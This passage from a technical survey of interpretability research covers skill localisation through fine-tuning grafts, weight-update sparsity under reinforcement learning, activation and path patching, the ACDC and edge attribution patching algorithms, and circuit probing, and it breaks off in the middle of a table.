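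The grafted models were also better calibrated: their confidence was closer to their accuracy. The average gap between the two fell from 7.5 to 2.5 percentage points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks. A graft this small cannot fit the training set perfectly, which probably keeps it from becoming overconfident. Size doesn't fully explain the improvement, though, because other methods that train a similarly small number of parameters had gaps two to three times as large as those of 0.05% grafts.

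Grafts also sometimes transferred better. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on SNLI, another test of the relation between two sentences, while its graft scored 80.1%. When Panigrahi and colleagues went back to the pretrained model and trained only the parameters in the graft, QNLI accuracy rose to 87.4% but SNLI accuracy was only 66.4%. The transfer therefore depended on the values that full fine-tuning had given those parameters, as well as on which parameters were in the graft.

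They also fine-tuned a single RoBERTa model on eight datasets at once and searched for one region per task. The regions barely overlapped, and the largest overlaps were between similar tasks, such as two sentiment datasets or SNLI and MNLI. Each region mostly helped only its own task and similar ones. Combining the regions for a group of tasks kept around 70% of the gains on that group. These searches started from an empty base mask. When every search started from the same set of parameters, those that changed most in fine-tuning, the regions overlapped more, so part of the separation depends on the starting point.

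### Is the skill local, or did training make it so?

Panigrahi and colleagues also tried setting the parameters outside the region to zero, as in the search for lottery tickets but without retraining. This failed even when the mask kept 90% of the parameters. A graft therefore depends on the pretrained model around it and locates only the part that fine-tuning added. Most of what a model needs to judge the sentiment of a film review, such as the meanings of words, is outside the 8,500 parameters. The method used to find the mask may also partly explain the failure at 90%, since Cao and colleagues had found masks over BERT that worked with the other parameters set to zero, though they also trained a new output layer.

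The other limit concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most of the experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, the usual choice for language models, they found no small graft that performed well. They did find such grafts when they added a penalty on the total distance the parameters moved.

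AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 1 and another's is steadily 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount and so tends to spread a change over many parameters. The two optimisers reached similar accuracy, so the number of parameters that hold a skill can vary between models that perform it about equally well. A small graft is therefore evidence more about the training run than about the task. But when Panigrahi and colleagues trained on several tasks together, AdamW produced separate regions without any penalty. They speculate that having to do well on many tasks encourages a model to localise its skills.

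A small region can also be sufficient without being necessary. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes a method that discards a randomly chosen share $p$ of the fine-tuning changes and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, each surviving change becomes ten times as large, so the total effect stays the same on average. Models fine-tuned on example answers performed about as well after losing 90% or even 99% of their changes. In such a model, the skill can't depend on any small set of changed weights, because a random draw would nearly always discard most of it.

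### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model typically writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after each kind of training. They counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. RL changed between 4% and 31.5% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%. Even after more than 8,000 steps of RL, DeepSeek-R1-Zero differed from its base model in only 14% of its weights.

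The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues restarted training from the same point and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, to test whether those weights were enough. With an RL method called PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. 90.5% of the two models' weights agreed to within the tolerance.

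Two runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL changes few weights because it trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Consistent with this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged.

### Changes lost to rounding

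Much of the apparent sparsity comes from the way computers store numbers. The usual format for large models, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) estimate that a weight $w$ must change by roughly $|w|/256$ before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate per step, so the stored value changes only after some 26 steps in the same direction. The training program normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small moves add up. In five models, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

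*RL's Razor* (2025) tested this most directly by repeating the same training in 32-bit numbers, which gave models with identical performance but no sparsity in their weight changes. The 70–95% of weights that appeared unchanged in the earlier comparison had therefore mostly received changes too small to store at lower precision.

A fixed tolerance can also miss real changes. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted every change in the stored value and found that RL had altered 8–64% of the weights, compared with 81–99% for supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity in RL. A stricter definition of change can reduce the count to zero. In two RL runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026),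 no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix.

Zhu and colleagues argue that RL favors certain weights and that rounding only makes this visible. Across five RL runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights in one layer had an IoU of 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. The changes tended to fall on small weights and not on those that contribute most to a matrix's main directions. When the researchers rotated some of the matrices without changing the model's function, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance in those layers.

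Rounding could also explain some of this, because it hides changes to large weights more than changes to small ones, and all five runs started with the same small weights. The rotation also changed which individual weights were small, so that test doesn't separate the two explanations. Zhu and colleagues got better evidence by training only chosen weights. Training the half that contributed most to the main directions worked worst, while training a selection that favoured the other weights and small ones worked almost as well as training all the weights.

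The optimiser matters here, as it did for grafting. In *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), RL with AdamW changed about 9% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, while RL with plain SGD changed about 0.01%. The two resulting models had nearly the same average score on six benchmarks, 55.6 and 55.8. AdamW probably changes more weights because it enlarges small updates enough for them to survive rounding.

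### Changed weights and the weights that carry a skill

An experiment that retrains only the weights that changed in an earlier run needs a control that trains other weights, to test whether the first set is special. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ran such a control in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and trained with RL. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets they tried matched or beat full training on mathematics and sorting tasks, although the subsets overlapped no more than expected by chance (an IoU of 0.005). Performance collapsed only when they trained around 0.01% of the weights or fewer. RL therefore doesn't seem to need any particular set of weights in these models, though they were small (at most 1.5 billion parameters) and training the subsets required learning rates at least 100 times higher than full training.

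Even fewer parameters can be enough if each one controls many weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train 13 numbers that determine a change to a Qwen2.5 model's weight matrices. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

Finding out which fine-tuning changes carry a skill requires undoing or transplanting them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies the changes to the original model from largest to smallest. Performance rose quickly over the largest 5% and slowly after that, and the smaller half contributed almost nothing. In *Learning to Foresee* (2026), interfering with the changes to a model's token embeddings barely affected its reasoning. RL also made large changes in the bottom and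 top layers, where reasoning was least sensitive to such interference. For models that reason about images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that freezing the late layers during RL greatly reduced the gain in reasoning, while freezing earlier layers reduced it less. In all these tests, some changes mattered much more than others, but the evidence locates a skill only by layer, which is much coarser than a graft.

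Two runs can also change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared how RL training had changed the same layer in pairs of models and found the changes nearly orthogonal. This is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured, because a mask records which weights changed but not the sign or size of each change.

Even the changes that produce a gain may not contain the skill. Qwen3-8B can answer either directly or after written reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained the direct mode with RL, then multiplied the resulting weight changes by a constant. The larger the changes, the more the direct answers resembled those of the reasoning mode. Accuracy on competition mathematics approached the reasoning mode's level, and the model began to write the marker that ends a block of reasoning,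 although it had never opened one. RL had apparently made an existing ability available in a mode that didn't normally use it. Grafting those changes onto the original model could restore the whole gain, but it would locate only what makes the ability available in direct mode, not the weights that implement it.

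## From pruning to automated circuit discovery: ACDC and edge attribution patching (2023)

The researchers described so far searched mostly for weights, neurons or heads, and they usually replaced whatever they removed with zero. Researchers looking for circuits instead removed edges, because a circuit has to specify which later components use a head's output. They replaced each removed edge's value with the value it would have had on a corrupted input. If both inputs call for a name, the corrupted value affects only which name the model predicts, whereas a zero would also remove the information that a name is needed.

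### Activation patching

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a metric. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The experimenter copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how far the metric moves back towards its clean value. Causal tracing works the same way, except that it corrupts the input with noise instead of using a different prompt.

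Nanda did this for the residual stream at every layer and token position of GPT-2 small. Only the stream at the second clause's name could restore the clean answer in the early layers, and only the stream at the last token could after a transition around layers 7 and 8. The information about who gives the bag therefore moves from the name to the last token in those layers. The experiment doesn't show what form this information takes. It could be the giver's name or a signal that this name has occurred before.

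Patching can also insert corrupted activations into the clean run. Inserting clean activations finds parts that are sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting corrupted ones finds parts that are necessary for it. For example, inserting clean activations detects both inputs to an OR gate but neither input to an AND gate, and inserting corrupted ones does the opposite. The methods in the rest of this section insert corrupted values into the clean run.

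Some researchers call activation patching an "interchange intervention", as Heimersheim and Nanda note. Its results depend on details such as the metric and the type of corruption. Researchers had used many variants with little consensus, so Zhang and Nanda (2024) examined the effects of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

Overwriting a head's output affects every later component that reads it, so ordinary activation patching can't isolate an edge. To do that, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which sends the replacement value only along chosen paths. For example, one can give the model's output layer the corrupted value of the MLP block in layer 10, while layer 11 still receives the clean value. Any change in the answer must then come from the direct connection between that block and the output layer.

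### Two circuits found by hand

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. They started at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing the contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from zero) caused the largest drops in the logit difference. These heads, which the researchers called name mover heads, attend strongly to the indirect object and copy it. When the researchers fed them a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to.

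They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8 that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. In a third round, they found the heads that detect that a name has occurred before and pass this information to these four. Together, the heads identify the names, discard the repeated one and output the remaining one.

In each round, the researchers patched each head, ran further experiments to work out what the important heads did, and decided where to search next. Removing all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads replaced them, so the researchers had to repeat part of the search on the damaged network to find those backups.

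The final circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, but it was probably incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The full model must have had ways to compensate that the circuit lacked. Still, their explanation that the model relies on detecting a repeated name correctly predicted that repeating the other name as well would confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

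Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a second circuit in the same model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They measured performance by the probability difference, which is the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of all other years. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the model scored 0.817. To make corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost every continuation valid.

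They first patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks to the output. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 and one head mattered most. An MLP block works on one position at a time, so these blocks could not have retrieved the start year on their own. They then repeated the patching for each of the four blocks and found heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the start year and bring it to the end of the sentence. The outputs of these heads indicate the start year, while the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of exactly the years after it.

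To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave clean inputs to its paths and corrupted inputs to everything else. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the clean and corrupted inputs, the difference fell to −0.366. The circuit was therefore mostly sufficient for the task, and the model could not do the task without it.

### ACDC step by step

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit discovery into three stages. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, then decide on a granularity, and finally patch repeatedly until they have removed as many connections as they can. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is an algorithm that automates the last stage.

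Let $G$ be the full computational graph and $H$ the part that remains, which is all of $G$ at the start. For a clean prompt $x_i$ and a corrupted prompt $x_i'$, $H(x_i, x_i')$ is the model's output on $x_i$ when every removed edge carries its value from $x_i'$. The algorithm measures how much the output has changed by the average KL divergence over the prompts:

$$D(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G(x_i)\,\|\,H(x_i, x_i')\big)$$

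It then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the components from the output back to the input, and start with the output.
2. Remove one edge that leads into the current component, which gives a smaller graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Compute $D(H_{\text{new}}) - D(H)$. If it is below a threshold $\tau$, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

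Suppose $\tau = 0.05$ and $D(H) = 0.10$. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.12, the change is 0.02, which is below $\tau$, so ACDC leaves the edge out. If removing the next edge raises the divergence from 0.12 to 0.30, the change is 0.18, so ACDC keeps that edge.

The reverse order imitates what researchers do by hand, and it also lets ACDC remove more edges. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output. Removing its incoming edges then changes $D$ by exactly zero, so ACDC removes them too. The threshold applies to each removal separately, so small increases in $D$ can add up. With $\tau = 0.01$, ACDC would allow a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.001, although together they raise it by 1.

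On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found manually, and they included all five of its component types. They made up about a quarter of that circuit, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version. The run set $\tau = 0.01585$ and used the task's own metric, probability difference, instead of KL divergence.

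For indirect object identification, a run with KL divergence found nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The run took only eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor because the researchers treated each head as a single node. Most of their experiments split each head into separate query, key and value nodes, and some of the larger runs took several hours.

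ACDC has also helped researchers study a behaviour that had no known circuit. Conmy and colleagues describe a project by Mathwin and colleagues on how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuit passed information about gender through the word "is", where the MLP block in layer 7 had more incoming connections than any other node. Path patching gave further evidence that this route mattered.

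### Turning two pruning methods into rivals

To judge ACDC, Conmy and colleagues needed other algorithms to compare it with, so they adapted subnetwork probing and the head importance score $I_h$.

For subnetwork probing, they first removed the probe, the output layer that Cao and colleagues had trained along with the mask. They then changed the training objective from predicting labels to matching the full model's output, as measured by KL divergence or the task's own metric. The third change was to mask activations instead of weights. If a component $C$ has mask value $m$, its output becomes

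$$m\,C(x) + (1-m)\,C(x')$$

A mask value of 1 gives the clean activation and a value of 0 gives the corrupted one, whereas the original method scaled the weights towards zero. Training still used the hard concrete distribution and a sparsity penalty. At the end, the researchers rounded each mask value to 0 or 1.

For the head importance score, they replaced the training loss with a metric $F$ chosen for the task, replaced zero with the corrupted activation, and extended the score from whole heads to MLP blocks and to the queries, keys and values inside each head. The result is

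$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\big)^T\,\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

Conmy and colleagues kept the components with the highest scores. Both adapted methods select components rather than edges, so the researchers counted every edge between two kept components as part of the circuit. This puts both methods at a disadvantage when circuits are compared by their edges.

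### How well the methods recovered known circuits

Conmy and colleagues treated the manual circuits as the correct answer and measured each method's true-positive and false-positive rates. The true-positive rate is the share of the manual circuit's edges that the method finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. The 68-edge circuit for greater-than has a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 0%. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, and plotting one against the other across thresholds gives a curve. The area under this curve is 1 for a method that ranks every circuit edge above every other edge, and 0.5 for random ranking. Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between tested settings pessimistically, so a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a method was worse than chance.

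The experiments used three language-model tasks. In the third, the docstring task, a four-layer model must predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Removed parts replaced with | Metric | Task | ACDC | Adapted subnetwork probing | Adapted head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value | KL divergence | Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Corrupted value | KL divergence | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
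| Corrupted value | KL divergence | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Corrupted value | Task's own | Indirect object | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Corrupted value | Task's own | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Corrupted value | Task's own | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Zero | KL divergence | Indirect object | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zero | KL divergence | Greater-than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
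| Zero | KL divergence | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |

With KL divergence and corrupted values, ACDC was the best method on all three tasks. It also led when Conmy and colleagues compared the methods by components instead of edges, so its advantage did not come only from how they counted edges. But with the task's own metric, it did worse than both other methods on two tasks, and its score on greater-than dropped from 0.853 to 0.461. The 68-edge result came from a run with that metric, so ACDC can evidently work well at a single threshold even when it does poorly over the whole range.

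The best replacement value also depended on the task. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights implement a known algorithm, so the correct circuit is certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros as replacement values, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted values.

The order in which ACDC tests a component's incoming edges can also matter. On a task that required a two-layer model to continue repeated text, the researchers got better results when they went through the heads of each layer in increasing order. Order also decides which input ACDC keeps in an OR gate. It removes the first input it tests, because the second is enough to produce the output, and then has to keep the second. In a toy model with such a gate, ACDC found one input, adapted subnetwork probing found one input plus some unnecessary parts, and the head importance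 score found neither input.

All three methods also tend to miss components that work against the right answer, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the indirect object task. Removing these heads increases the logit difference, so ACDC always removes them when it uses that metric. With KL divergence, ACDC kept them only at a very low threshold, at which it also kept heads that Wang and colleagues had not found.

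Conmy and colleagues also tested whether a search might create a circuit instead of finding one. They shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained model, which destroyed its ability to do the task, and then searched for a circuit that reproduced the original model's output. All methods did much worse on the shuffled model than on the trained one. However, head importance and subnetwork probing with zeros still improved the shuffled model's match to the original, and subnetwork probing with corrupted values did so to some extent. They concluded that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

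The manual circuits are an uncertain standard. On the docstring task, the full model favours the right name by an average logit difference of 0.48. The 37-edge manual circuit scores −1.6, so it favours a wrong name, and ACDC's similar 34-edge circuit scores −1.7. A larger ACDC circuit with 258 edges scores 0.58, but it would look worse if every edge outside the manual circuit were counted as a mistake.

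Even for the indirect object circuit, the score depends on the test. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference with mean ablation, while Conmy and colleagues' version reached 79% with corrupted values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used corrupted values from prompts with the subject's name swapped, and the circuit's logit difference was higher than the full model's (4.11 against 3.55). They also tested their own method, which looks for patterns in head outputs that occur only in clean prompts. It took seconds instead of hours and scored higher than ACDC and its two rivals, except on the docstring edges, which ACDC recovered better.

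In Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau calls ACDC's results "relatively poor" and attributes its influence mainly to its framing. ACDC presented circuit discovery as a task for an algorithm, which could be tested against known circuits. The table supports Bau's view, since no method in it is best in every setting.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Nanda had proposed attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all patches at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this idea to edges.

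Let $e$ be the value an edge carries, $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ its values on the two prompts, and $L$ the metric on the clean prompt as a function of $e$. A Taylor series around the clean value, cut off after the first-order term, gives

$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) \approx L(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^T\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e = e_{\text{clean}}}$$

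The last term estimates how much patching this edge alone would change the metric. Edge attribution patching scores each edge by the absolute value of this estimate, averaged over pairs of prompts, and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges.

The gradients for all the edges come from a single backward pass. A component's input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges, so increasing any of those values by a small amount has the same effect as increasing the input by that amount. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is therefore

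$$\left|\big(u(x') - u(x)\big)^T\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}\right|$$

where $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the input to $v$. Two forward passes supply every $u(x)$ and $u(x')$, one backward pass supplies every gradient, and each edge then needs only a subtraction and a dot product.

This is the head importance formula with a different unit and a different baseline. Setting the replacement value to zero turns the difference into $-u(x)$. If the whole head is the unit, the gradient becomes the one with respect to the head's output, and the score is

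$$\left|u(x)^T\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u(x)}\right|$$

which is the quantity that Michel and colleagues averaged to rank heads for pruning. Conmy and colleagues had already changed the baseline in their adapted score, and they noted that the result equals attribution patching apart from the absolute value. Syed and colleagues took the remaining step from components to edges.

Whether a component appears to matter can depend on the baseline. Suppose a component outputs $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(0, 1)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$.

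| Replacement value | Change in output | Estimated change in the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, $(0, 0)$ | $(-2, -1)$ | $-2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times (-1) = 0$ |
| Corrupted, $(0, 1)$ | $(-2, 0)$ | $-2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times (-1) = -1$ |

The second number is the same on both prompts. With the zero baseline, removing it raises the metric by 1, which cancels the loss of 1 from removing the first number. The corrupted baseline leaves the second number unchanged, so the estimate shows only the effect of the first.

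Scoring edges can also reveal a component that scoring whole components would miss. The estimate is linear, so a component's score is the sum of its outgoing edges' scores before absolute values are taken. If a component has two outgoing edges that score +1 and −1, it scores 0 even though both edges matter.

### How accurate the estimate is

Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC on the same three tasks. Edge attribution patching had the largest area under the curve on two tasks and on average, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

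This success doesn't come from estimating each patch accurately. On the docstring task, where the model was small enough to actually patch every edge, the estimated and true effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues concluded that the estimates were about twice too large. That conclusion is doubtful, because a weak correlation flattens the fitted line even when the estimates are the right size overall. If they used ordinary least squares, the estimated and true effects varied by about the same amount, so the estimates would be noisy more than inflated.

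Some individual estimates were clearly too large. When the researchers gradually moved several edges from their clean value to their corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a slope taken at the clean value overestimates the total change. The estimates were worst for edges from the token and position embeddings.

For choosing a circuit, it may be enough that important edges tend to get larger scores. On the indirect object task, edges in the manual circuit had scores spread further from zero, and only six edges outside it scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, since patching them lowers the logit difference, while edges from the heads that oppose the right answer had mostly positive scores. Taking the absolute value lets both into the circuit, whereas ACDC discards the edges from the opposing heads when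 it uses the logit difference.

Nanda had seen a similar pattern when testing attribution patching on this task. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads and most layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a large change. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real patches. False negatives are then a more serious problem than false positives, because researchers are unlikely to check a part that seems unimportant. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways attribution patching produces false negatives.

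Edge attribution patching doesn't work with KL divergence. The divergence between the full model and itself is zero, and KL divergence is never negative, so the clean run is at a minimum. Every gradient there is zero, so every edge scores zero regardless of its importance. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score had the same problem near a minimum of the training error. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem with edge attribution patching by using the tasks' own metrics. By the same argument, the adapted head importance score should have been zero for every component under KL divergence, so it is unclear what its results for that metric in the table above represent.

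### Cost, and using the two methods together

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges. Nearly every pair of components in different layers is connected, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges. Syed and colleagues incorrectly write that the number of runs grows "exponentially" with the number of components. Exponential growth would multiply the number of runs by a fixed factor with each added component.

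The amount of computation is still a serious limit, since each run also takes longer in a larger model. According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, ACDC can't handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters. Gradient estimates need the same three passes however many parts are scored. Nanda estimates that they are about 30,000 times faster than real patches for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

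Edge attribution patching is fast, but it scores each edge as if all the others were intact. It may therefore drop both inputs of an OR gate, whereas ACDC would keep one.

Syed and colleagues therefore tried using edge attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this recovered the manual circuit better than edge attribution patching alone, and they recommend the combination for future work. ACDC can remove edges that edge attribution patching scored too high, but it can't restore edges that the first step discarded.

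## Circuit probing: masks trained to find an intermediate variable (2023–2025)

ACDC and edge attribution patching identify the parts of a model that contribute to its answers. A narrower question is whether the model computes one particular quantity, called an intermediate variable, on the way to an answer. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is", and it could do this by first computing that the subject, "keys", is plural. Researchers can often guess one such variable without knowing the rest of the algorithm.

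In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers Using Circuit Probing* (posted in November 2023 with "Causal" in place of "Intermediate", and revised in February 2025), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick proposed a way to test whether a transformer computes a hypothesized intermediate variable. Circuit probing trains a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block until the block's outputs are grouped by the variable's value. The researchers then remove the neurons that the mask kept, to see whether the model needs them.

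### Reading, erasing and swapping a variable

Before circuit probing, the standard tool for finding intermediate variables was a probe. A linear probe scores each label by a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer and can learn more complicated rules. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can learn something that the model never represented. They gave each word a random but fixed part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only predict such labels by memorising them. On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. Adding one hidden layer barely changed accuracy on the real labels, at 97.3%, but raised it to 92.8% on the random ones because the probe could memorise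 much better.

A model may not use a property even when a probe can detect it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing properties from BERT's last layer. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time before the erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

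| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the commonest label (%) | Words right after erasing the property (%) | Words right after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe identified where phrases start fairly well, but erasing that information did no harm, so BERT apparently didn't need it at that stage. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than the control. The result for dependencies is hard to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasing the property. *Emergent Vision-Shaped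 Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a model in which probes reached at least 99.9% accuracy in some layers, but interventions there had no spatially selective effect.

A third approach, causal abstraction analysis, changes the variable's value instead of deleting it. Researchers first write a causal graph of the whole task, showing every variable and how the variables combine. They then look for a subspace of the activations that corresponds to one variable, and replace its contents with those from another input. If the subspace does correspond to the variable, the model should give the answer that the graph predicts for the new value. This test provides strong evidence, but it is hard to write such a graph for predicting the next word of English text.

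Circuit probing needs only one variable, like a probe, and it tests whether the model depends on the neurons it finds.

### How the mask is trained

The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each input by the hypothesised variable, for example "singular subject" or "plural subject".
2. Choose one attention or MLP block and a token position, and record what the block adds to the residual stream there.
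3. Freeze the weights and train a mask over the block's neurons so that inputs with the same label produce similar outputs and inputs with different labels produce different ones.
4. Test whether the outputs reveal the label on new inputs, then invert the mask and test the whole model without those neurons.

The researchers repeat this for every block. A "neuron" here is a column of any weight matrix in the block. They train the mask with continuous sparsification, which gradually sharpens a soft mask into zeros and ones. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori and Pavlick, 2023) describes the software library that implements it for models such as GPT-2 and BERT.

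Let $z_i$ be the masked block's output on input $i$, and $y_i$ that input's label. For a batch of $b$ inputs, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\ y_j=y_i} e^{\cos(z_i,\,z_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\cos(z_i,\,z_k)}}\;+\;\lambda\sum_n m_n$$

The first part is a version of the soft nearest neighbours loss. Cosine similarity, $\cos(z_i,z_j)$, is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If one picks a neighbour for $z_i$ at random, favouring similar outputs, the fraction is the probability that the neighbour has the same label. The second part is the sparsity term, which adds $\lambda$ for each neuron the mask keeps.

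*Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) gives the standard version, which takes the logarithm of the fraction and uses squared distances divided by a temperature. Lepori and colleagues omit both the logarithm and the temperature. Their formula also has a cosine distance in the exponent without a minus sign, which as written would push outputs with the same label apart. Their text describes the opposite effect, so the formula above uses similarity.

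A block with two neurons shows what the loss does. Neuron A writes $(1, 0)$ to the stream if the subject is plural and $(-1, 0)$ if it is singular. Neuron B writes $(0, 3)$ or $(0, -3)$ for some reason unrelated to number. The block has four possible outputs:

| Subject | B writes | Full output | Output with B masked |
|---|---|---|---|
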